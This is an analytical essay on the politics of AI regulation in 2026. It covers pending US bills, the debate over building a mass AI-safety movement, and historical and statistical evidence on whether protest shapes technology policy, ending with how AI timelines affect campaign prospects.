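When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair every committee and can subpoena testimony and documents from company executives without Trump's agreement. They could ask, for instance, for the internal messages that OpenAI and Anthropic staff wrote during the pauses of summer 2026. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of discovering them, but the request isn't binding unless Congress makes it law. If a company defied a subpoena, Congress would have to go to court, which is slow, or rely on Trump's Justice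 Department to prosecute.

Congress also controls federal spending. It could give the government's AI testing centre far more money, or bar officials from using federal money to sue states over their AI laws. Trump could veto such a spending bill, but he would risk a partial government shutdown. The National Law Review expects AI provisions to be more likely to pass in spending or defence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway, than as separate bills.

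Like most bills, a separate law would need 60 votes to proceed under the Senate's filibuster rule, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats could change the filibuster rule by themselves, but Trump could still veto the bill.

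These are some of the main bills, with their status in late November 2026 according to Lau and colleagues and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026):

| Bill | Main effect | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Requires incident reports and independent audits; lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting it |
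| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires developers to be able to shut systems down; lets the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, plans to push it |
| CLAIM Act | Makes developers liable for harmful conduct by AI that would be illegal for a person | Discussion draft |
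| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips to China | Possible addition to the defence bill |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Changes federal permitting and protects electricity customers from data-centre costs | Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance it |

Any bill that this Congress doesn't finish will expire in early January, and supporters will have to introduce it again.

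The FRONTIER Act would give the government emergency authority over models. It lacked that authority in June 2026 and had to use export law against Anthropic instead. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This would satisfy many Democrats but remove much of the reason for companies and Republicans to support the bill. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him.

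Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence goes much further and looks unlikely to survive a veto. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured computer systems. Some existing models can arguably do both, so lawyers would have to settle how many criteria a model must meet before the ban applies.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want the federal standards agency to write safety rules, while others want AI companies to have charters like those of banks. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single select committee on AI because they want to keep their jurisdictions. The National Law Review warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, but says the Republicans' defeat could lead Trump to accept a compromise. By mid-November, the Senate had found it easiest to agree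 on the bill on electricity costs.

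## The dispute over a mass movement for AI safety

AI safety advocates, the people who had worried longest about frontier models, mostly played no part in the growth of the campaigns against data centres. They fear that an advanced system could escape human control or help someone kill a great many people, and some think it could cause human extinction. For years they mainly tried to persuade officials and companies in private, through research, briefings and draft laws. By 2025 the industry was lobbying hard and the Trump administration had little interest in new rules, so some advocates wanted to organise the public. Others, who also wanted stricter rules, thought this would be a serious mistake.

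### Leicht's case against a movement

The commentator Anton Leicht argued against a mass movement in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that most people who favour AI regulation worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, or dislike technology companies. A large movement would have to recruit them with simple claims, but useful safety policy is complicated and keeps changing. A movement formed around halting development at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025.

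Leicht thought supporters would resist updating such a demand, because people committed to a specific goal often see changing it as betrayal. He pointed to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one demand, but nobody could transfer that support to another cause afterwards.

Supporters also can't tell whether they are making progress. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expected more popular causes to take over a movement with so little to guide it. Politicians could then satisfy its members with rules that did little for safety.

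Leicht feared that a failed movement would do damage too. He gave public opposition much of the credit for the Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws, and thought it had worked because senators believed it was genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 campaigners mainly as evidence of what many other voters think. Campaigners whom a foundation paid to recruit are much weaker evidence, and opponents could point to the funding to dismiss real public concern as well. Experts might also lose credibility if they shared donors with protesters. Leicht preferred narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

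His point about changing demands seems weaker than the others. Campaigners against nuclear tests kept one demand for years and left the details to negotiators, so a movement may not need to follow every technical development.

### The case for outside pressure

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and wants to halt the development of the most dangerous AI. Holly Elmore, who leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, argues that outside pressure helps the people who negotiate quietly. Her example is animal welfare, where meat companies are more willing to make promises to moderate charities when other groups are campaigning against the companies. An AI company under similar pressure might invite independent testers in, whereas now testers have to ask for access. She also thinks that a call for a pause puts the burden on companies to prove their models safe.

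Da Rui and Fournes, of PauseAI's international leadership, made their case in a 2026 post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a conference at the European Parliament where Saskia Bricmont, a member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They conclude that good briefings fail because lawmakers have nothing to gain by acting on them. The post is an appeal for funds, so they had reason to present their prospects favourably, but Bricmont's answer is what one would expect if they were right.

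PauseAI's organisers campaign for a single demand, a pause under a binding international treaty. They say they would support a different measure if it worked better, though, as Leicht had warned, their volunteers might find that switch harder than they would. To prevent a takeover of the organisation, they require national groups to follow a charter, and the central team can withdraw a group's right to use the name. These rules could stop a local PauseAI group from turning into a campaign against data centres, but they can't stop a much larger campaign from growing outside PauseAI.

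PauseAI was still small. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. The opponents of GM crops had succeeded without huge crowds, but they could press sympathetic governments and supermarkets.

Other advocates wanted to recruit people who were already angry. Transformer interviewed Alex McCoy for *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people outside the field). McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to legislate on AI and thinks the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the law. If safety advocates avoid ordinary politics, he says, Congress will leave their concerns out. He would build protests around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because he doubts that talk of extinction among rich people in San Francisco will bring out hundreds of people.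 Leicht told Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

Transformer concludes that quiet persuasion by experts isn't working. That is too strong. Mass mobilization played little part in passing the frontier-model laws in California and New York, although both laws ended up weaker than their sponsors first wanted.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

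Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to court filings, he had warned in writing of humanity's "impending extinction". In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

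Police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house two days later, in an apparently unconnected case. *AI populism's warning shots* recounts that earlier that month Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had recently approved a data centre in his district, woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

The man accused of the petrol bombing had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked in the online forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When the group said yes, he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

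People drew nearly opposite lessons from the attack on Sam Altman's house. In interviews with Goldman (2026), for *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed leading figures who keep insisting that extinction is imminent, since they can radicalise anxious young followers without calling for violence. Elmore had been on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and resented the association with the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought that nonviolent organising now mattered more, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer likewise suggested that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according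 to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

One case can't settle the dispute. If the prosecutors are right, the accused had encountered both the frightening message and groups offering peaceful ways to act on it, and still turned to violence. But nobody can count the people such groups may have kept from violence. Transformer adds that decades of alarming climate warnings haven't led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

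The aftermath fit Leicht's warning about reputations, because peaceful campaigners had to answer for a man who held no position in their groups. Some advocates had also made themselves easy to criticize. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording.

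### Extinction or everyday harms

Anyone who wants a movement has to decide what to warn people about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on two studies. For the first, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems.

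That survey measured attitudes but didn't test which warnings would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. To find out, the researchers ran an online test in October 2025 with a separate sample of 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

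Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth of six.

The test measured only relative appeal, so warnings of extinction could still motivate some people despite coming last, and a small number who care intensely could sustain a campaign. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone went on to sign or write anything. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one could distort the result, and a line about an AI therapist did lower the score for mental health. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the most popular theme, may therefore produce fewer campaigners than its score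 suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on catastrophic risk could backfire, but they think one about everyday harms could also make catastrophes less likely. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, might lead to compulsory tests before release and independent audits, which could then cover more dangerous abilities. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Companies can also resolve everyday complaints without making their models safer. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to subsidise electricity rates and use less water where it was building data centres, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. Neighbours worried about their bills might reasonably accept that offer, though it would not make frontier models safer.

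### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the most advanced work. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

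Signatories to the frontier lab employee open letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. PauseAI's demand excludes those who think it is not yet time.

The letter was only partly popular pressure. Many of the signatories worked for companies that others ran, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and they already had a large say in how fast their companies moved. The companies badly need their researchers, as the Lancashire mills needed workers, but the signatories didn't threaten to strike, and they addressed their request to the government rather than to their employers. Far fewer people signed than the 50,000 who, according to the Center for AI Safety, had endorsed an earlier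 public letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, but officials would have trouble dismissing the signatories as people who didn't understand the technology.

OpenAI told CNN that it agreed development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold (2026) wrote *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Their statements committed OpenAI and Anthropic to little, since neither promised to slow down by itself. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, a company that stopped alone would fall behind rivals that carried on, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

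The letter's effect is hard to judge. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman was already suggesting publicly that development might have to slow, and the companies' pauses in August and September didn't depend on the international tools the employees had requested.

### Leicht's predictions by December 2026

Leicht was right that a simpler and more popular cause would attract the crowds. Data centres lost nearly every local vote in 2026, while protests about AI safety drew a few hundred people at most. But the opponents of data centres started from their own local complaints rather than capturing a safety movement, and they would probably have organised even if PauseAI had never existed. Safety advocates could have followed all of Leicht's advice and still faced a popular movement with other priorities.

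That movement didn't push safety out of politics. Candidates who favoured AI regulation gained seats in November, and some of them opposed both data centres and advanced AI development. In the Senate, however, the bill on electricity costs had advanced further than any bill on dangerous models. Leicht had predicted this kind of mismatch. It also fits McCoy's claim, because people had organised in large numbers over their electricity bills but not over the risk of extinction.

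Professional advocates provided the clearest example of drift. In *The Flood*, an essay from mid-2026, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI safety rules, ran advertisements against the congresswoman Lori Trahan. She and Jay Obernolte had drafted a bill that would make the most ambitious state safety laws federal and strengthen the government's testing centre, but also override many state laws. Leicht says the advertisements ignored the bill's safety merits, and that one ended with a vigil for dead children. He thinks the group had allied itself with child-safety campaigners, unions and populists who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models.

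Leicht liked the draft, so he isn't neutral. The group was also betting that a better offer would come, and by November Trahan was rewriting a related bill to preserve stronger state laws, though no such bill had yet become law. Still, if Leicht's account is fair, the safety message gave way to more popular ones even without a mass movement. Several of the allies were narrow groups of the kind he had recommended, which suggests that such groups face the same problem once they need each other's support.

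His worry about constantly changing demands looks less serious than it did in 2025. In 2026 PauseAI was asking for much the same thing as in 2023, and by then more than a thousand people in the industry wanted the means to slow it down. Officials would still have to decide which models a pause covered and revise that decision as the technology changed.

The prediction that sponsored campaigns would discredit real concern is the hardest to check. Marc Andreessen and others dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". But candidates evidently believed the anger about data centres was genuine, since they spent heavily on advertisements about it. Nobody knows how they would have treated a large crowd recruited with safety donors' money, because no such crowd appeared.

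Leicht's advice had softened by mid-2026. In 2025 he had urged funders to keep well away from movement-building, but in *The Flood* he wanted donors to support a much wider range of organisations and told those who believed in a pause to go ahead and fund the groups calling for one.

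## What the cases have in common and what statistical studies add

Leicht drew on the Brexit and road safety movements for his argument, and Elmore drew on the animal welfare movement for hers. A single well-chosen example can support almost any advice, so comparing the cases is more useful. The table covers the four historical technologies and three episodes in AI politics. Nuclear power and genetic engineering have two rows each because governments dealt with each technology in opposite ways.

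| Case | Agenda | Decision | Content | Enforcement | Years from first mobilisation to an enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ten-hour day | Workers and Tory reformers | Parliament | Campaigners, then the Home Secretary | State inspectors | 20 |
| Nuclear test ban | Campaigners | Three governments | Officials | Each side's own detection equipment | 9 |
| French reactors | Officials and EDF | Government | Officials and EDF | State-owned EDF | No mobilisation; 11 from the plan to the first 18 reactors |
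| German nuclear phase-out | Local opponents, then the Greens | Governments that included or feared the Greens | Ministers, power companies and Parliament | Federal law | 27 to the first law, 48 to the last closure |
| US recombinant DNA guidelines | Biologists | Biologists, then the NIH | NIH committee | NIH, through its grants | 2 |
| European GM moratorium | Environmental groups | National governments | Governments and the Commission | Governments and supermarkets | Under 3 |
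| US testing of frontier models | Anthropic | President Trump | White House and security agencies | None | No enforced rule; 4 months to a voluntary one |
| California's SB 53 | A state senator and advocacy groups | Legislature and governor | The senator, using advice from the governor's experts | State attorney general | Under 2, to signature |
| Piqua's data-centre ban | Residents | Voters | Residents and a statewide campaign | City officials | 1, to the vote |

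The year counts are less precise than they appear. The European count starts with the first shipments of GM soybeans in 1996, but German Greens had been objecting since the 1980s. The decision column is less informative than the others because usually only a government can make a binding rule, whoever pushed for it.

People outside government and industry put the issue on the agenda in five of the nine rows, and in California advocacy groups did so together with a senator. In the recombinant DNA row, biologists raised the alarm about their own experiments, and in the row on testing frontier models, Anthropic raised it about its own model. Officials set the agenda only in the row on French reactors, where they were promoting a technology, not restraining one.

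Outsiders seldom controlled what a rule required. Piqua is the clear exception, but its rule was a ban, which takes few words to write. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which isn't in the table, was a partial exception. British campaigners got the ten-hour law they wanted in 1847, but the Home Secretary later rewrote it. Public bodies helped enforce every rule that was enforced, though European supermarkets did much of the enforcement on GM crops.

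Popular pressure took longest to succeed where an industry was already running, as in the British mills and the German power stations. Opponents of GM crops and of Piqua's data centre won much sooner, when little had been planted or built nearby. SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern, because it applied to companies already in business and took under two years, though it mostly requires them to publish and report information. The French anti-nuclear movement doesn't fit either. It opposed many reactors that had not yet been built and still lost, as Kitschelt's framework would predict.

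### Aerosols and drugs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts, fit most of these patterns. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, credits environmental groups with publicising the danger and helping to bring about the first American bans, which he dates to 1977. Many consumers stopped buying CFC spray cans, and some manufacturers dropped the chemicals before a federal ban on most such cans took effect in 1978. Outsiders had helped set the agenda, and officials wrote the rule. The federal ban took only four years, even though companies had been selling the cans for decades. They could switch cheaply to pumps or other gases, so the cost of changing may matter more than whether an industry already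 exists. Campaigners played a smaller part in the treaty of 1987, which followed the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. Scientists advising US agencies pushed for strict terms, and the manufacturer DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. By an estimate Harrison gives, the United States would also have gained $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if it had acted alone. He thinks a Friends of the Earth boycott helped change the British aerosol industry's position before governments tightened the treaty in 1990, but he is unsure how much.

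US drug approval fits the pattern less well, because officials wanted stronger rules before most of the public did. The government's chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, had campaigned for regulation for years before journalists exposed dangerous patent medicines and Congress banned adulterated and misbranded drugs in 1906. By 1933 the FDA was backing a stronger bill, but Congress passed a new law only in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about a hundred people. The law required companies to give the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In the summer of 1962, Americans learned that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. That October Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the agency's approval. Senator Estes Kefauver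 already had a drug bill before Congress, but he had been more concerned with prices, and his colleagues removed most of the price provisions. Women's and consumer groups had lobbied for the 1938 law, but neither reform had a movement comparable to the Ten Hours movement behind it. The history is good evidence for preparing rules and expertise early, but it also warns that preparation may not be enough, since Congress acted only after people had died, five years after the FDA backed a stronger bill.

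### Does policy follow opinion?

Case studies can't show how often the public gets its way. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro 1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion was often a direct cause of policy and affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They also warned against assuming that American government responds to the public everywhere.

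*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) reports that in studies of this kind, policy changes in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. That is a modest result, since chance alone would match the direction half the time. The public may also be taking its views from others. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey) found that television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences, and that commentators and experts had strong effects. If experts persuade voters and officials at the same time, opinion and policy will move together even if officials never look at a poll.

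Another possibility is that officials respond to rich people who happen to agree with everyone else. Benjamin Page, who had co-written the 1983 study, tested this with Martin Gilens. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side, and whether the government made the change within four years.

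Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest-group positions each predicted policy when examined separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. With the other two held constant, the chance of a policy change was about 30% whether a small minority or a large majority of middle-income people wanted it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly against to strongly in favour. Together, the three explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so either the measures were crude or many other factors affect policy.

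Bashir (2015) was among the critics of the study. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of affluent and middle-income Americans were on the same side of about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. By those figures, middle-income Americans lost to the affluent on fewer than 6% of all the questions.

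The two findings are compatible, because Branham and his colleagues counted only which side had a majority, while Gilens and Page also considered how large the support was. Gilens and Page themselves noted that the groups' preferences were closely related, and called the result "democracy by coincidence". They added that the groups disagreed on important subjects, including taxes, trade and the regulation of companies. The critics' count makes the study much less alarming about how often ordinary Americans get the policies they want, but it doesn't show that their opinions caused those policies.

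All of this concerns opinion, which isn't the same as popular pressure. Gilens and Page also describe mass-based groups, such as labour unions, as having little or no independent influence, but their own estimates don't support this. These groups had a statistically clear effect, a little over half as large as that of business groups. An average mass-based group had about as much influence as an average business group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each issue. Organising therefore seems to give people some influence over policy that answering a pollster doesn't.

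Blocking a change is also easier than winning one. Even when at least 80% of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. This bias toward the status quo helps residents who want a town to refuse a data centre more than it helps people who want Congress to pass a law on frontier models.

### Rain at the Tea Party rallies

Protest is harder to study than opinion because people tend to protest where they already have support. A large conservative rally before a Republican victory may have contributed nothing to it. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get around this problem. The Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to the federal government's economic policies, held more than 500 rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Between 440,000 and 810,000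 people attended.

Rain roughly halved attendance. Nobody chose the weather, so the researchers could compare wet counties with dry ones where rain had been equally likely, much as the Swing riot study used clay soils. In the 2010 House elections, an average of 15% of the whole population voted Republican, and this share was about one percentage point higher in dry counties than in wet ones. The Republicans' share of the votes cast was 1.55 points higher. If this happened only because the rallies were larger, each extra protester brought in about 12 more Republican votes, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21.

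Members of Congress from districts that stayed dry during the 2009 rallies also voted more conservatively in 2010. Of the 24 votes scored by the American Conservative Union, they cast about one more conservative vote than members from wet districts. Dry counties had 13% more local Tea Party organisers, and good weather in 2009 about doubled the size of the next year's rallies. Madestam and colleagues infer that the first rallies mattered because people met there and went on to organise. The effects of rain on the first rallies lasted even though a rally that was small because of rain gave politicians no new information about what voters thought.

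The estimate of 12 votes depends on the assumption that rain affected the election only by keeping protesters at home. But newspapers in places where it rained also wrote less about the Tea Party that week, and the coverage may have won votes by itself. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the results would still show how important the first rallies were. A single storm can also soak hundreds of neighbouring counties, so one day's weather provides fewer independent comparisons than there are counties. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced an overall effect as large.

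This is much better evidence of protest's effects than a case where a law followed a protest, but the study covers only elections and votes in Congress. It can't show whether protest affects the content of a rule or its enforcement. Unlike the campaign for an AI pause, the Tea Party also had a major party that held similar views and wanted its supporters' votes.

### The 3.5% figure

Activists often quote a turnout target of 3.5% of the population, which is much higher than the Tea Party needed. Attendance at its rallies averaged about 0.16% of a county's population. The 3.5% figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that no campaign in a large historical dataset had failed once that share of the population took part in its biggest event. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, took this to mean about two million people in Britain, according to PBS (2023). In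 the United States it would mean about 12 million.

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had an aim such as overthrowing a government or winning independence, and counted as a success if it achieved the whole aim within a year of its peak (Commons Library). Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and (mis)use of research*, points out that the data mainly concern the overthrow of autocratic governments, a very different task from changing climate policy in Britain.

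A huge crowd can bring down a ruler because it disrupts the country and convinces the people he depends on, such as business leaders and soldiers, to abandon him. Mass protest cannot settle technology policy in the same way. If 12 million Americans marched for a pause in AI development, Congress would still have to pass a law and officials would have to enforce it. Technology campaigns can also succeed with far fewer people, as the campaign against GM crops showed.

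Even for revolutions, the figure is less reliable than it sounds. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes it as a summary of past movements and not necessarily a guide to action. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–14 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, while most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. The movements in the data were not aiming for that number, and a campaign that concentrates on reaching it might draw the crowd without building the organisation and wider support that usually lay behind such crowds. Circumstances have also changed. According to the Ash Center at Harvard, which houses Chenoweth's research group, mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010.

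### Harrison's estimates

Harrison tried to put numbers on protests about particular technologies. For each decision, he estimated how likely it was with the protests and how likely it would have been without them. The difference is his measure of their influence:

| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancelling SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
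| Cancelling SPICE, a British one | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan's giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandoning its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Particular British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–23 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
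| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |

An estimate of 30–50 percentage points could mean, for example, that protest raised the chance of a moratorium on GM crops from 40% to between 70% and 90%.

Harrison based these ranges on judgement rather than calculating them from data, though he calls them confidence intervals. He says he spent only two to four hours on each case, apart from his longer study of GM crops, and asked experts to tell him what he had missed. Nobody can check whether his ranges are too high or too narrow, because nobody can observe, for example, a Germany that never had an anti-nuclear movement.

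Harrison's reasons are more useful than the numbers. SCoPEx and SPICE both aimed to study ways of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere. Harvard postponed a SCoPEx test flight in Sweden about a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, objected. SPICE's lead scientist said he cancelled his project because of a conflict of interest over a patent application, so Harrison gives protest less credit there. Universities ran both projects, and Harrison expects universities to give way more easily than companies that have invested heavily.

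He also credits protest with less influence over treaties than over the related domestic decisions, which fits the history of the test ban. His range for Germany seems reasonable if "protests" means the marches after Fukushima, but low if the word also covers the decades of campaigning that helped to create the Greens.

### Forgotten failures and quiet successes

Harrison looked for technologies that protest might have influenced, so it isn't surprising that he found some. The comparison of the seven cases has a similar fault, because it leaves out the Luddites, the Baruch Plan and PauseAI, none of which produced a lasting restriction. Suppose a hundred movements had tried to restrict a technology and ten had succeeded. If historians wrote about all ten but only five of the failures, readers would think that two movements in three succeed.

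People also overlook officials who succeed quietly, because an agency that removes a hazard before it hurts anyone may leave behind no protest, scandal or book. Parliament's quiet extension of factory law after 1860, for example, is much less well known than the struggle over the cotton mills. No row in the table shows officials starting a restriction by themselves, but that may be due more to which cases people write about than to how officials behave.

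The bias doesn't always favour popular pressure, because people forget its small victories too. Harrison mentions a review of 61 automated systems, for tasks such as detecting fraud, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. Protest was key to many of the cancellations, but he set them aside because the reasons for building the systems were so unlike those for building frontier AI. Officials' failures are just as easy to forget, as when an agency drafts a rule and drops it before most people have heard of it.

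Large datasets can have the same problem. Alexei Anisin has criticised Chenoweth and Stephan's data for omitting both failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, according to the *3.5% rule* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Gilens and Page did better by including proposals that were never adopted, but only those that pollsters had asked about. The rainfall study includes the counties where bad weather disrupted the rally. A comparable study of technologies would start with a list of hazards drawn up in, say, 1970, before anyone knew which would lead to protests or laws, and follow them all.

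## How transformative AI would change the power of governments and publics

Lancashire millworkers had some power over mill owners because nobody could run a mill without them. European shoppers could stop GM crops because supermarkets wanted their money, and German opponents of nuclear power had decades to win over political parties. Transformative AI might weaken popular pressure by making workers easy to replace and leaving campaigners little time. It could also give officials much better tools, or leave them unable to control a technology they could have controlled a few years earlier.

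### How much time campaigns would have

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

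The forecasters were predicting different things. A company could have an automated coder years before AI meets the panel's definition, which requires it to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The two dates still serve as a fast and a slow case. The table is based on a campaign for strict rules on frontier models that starts in January 2027 and takes as long as one of the earlier efforts. The last column counts instead from May 2023, when PauseAI began.

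| Earlier effort | Time it took | End date if it starts in January 2027 | End date if it started in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piqua's data-centre ban | 1 year | January 2028 | May 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 19 months | August 2028 | December 2024 |
| US recombinant DNA guidelines | 2 years | January 2029 | May 2025 |
| European GM moratorium | Just under 3 years | Late 2029 | Early 2026 |
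| Nuclear test ban | 9 years | 2036 | 2032 |
| British ten-hour day | 20 years | 2047 | 2043 |
| First German phase-out law | 27 years | 2054 | 2050 |

A campaign that starts in 2027 would finish before Kokotajlo's date only if it were as quick as Piqua's. At the pace of any of the other campaigns except the German one, it would finish before 2050. Counting from 2023 gives campaigners more time, but a movement as fast as the one against GM crops would have won by early 2026, and PauseAI had not won by then.

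This calculation makes campaigns look more successful than they are because it leaves out those that never won. The deadline it uses may also be too strict, since a rule adopted in 2030 could still do a lot of good if companies took years to find wider uses for automated coders.

Governments can act much faster when they already have the money and the legal powers. Operation Warp Speed went from announcement to an authorised vaccine in seven months, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models out of use with a single order. But Britain's factory inspectors waited 11 years for Parliament to fix the main weaknesses in their powers. Movements usually need longer than governments to act, so fast AI progress favours officials over movements, provided the officials have powers they can use at once. It favours companies even more, since they can train a new model without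 anyone's permission. Slow progress would help the public most.

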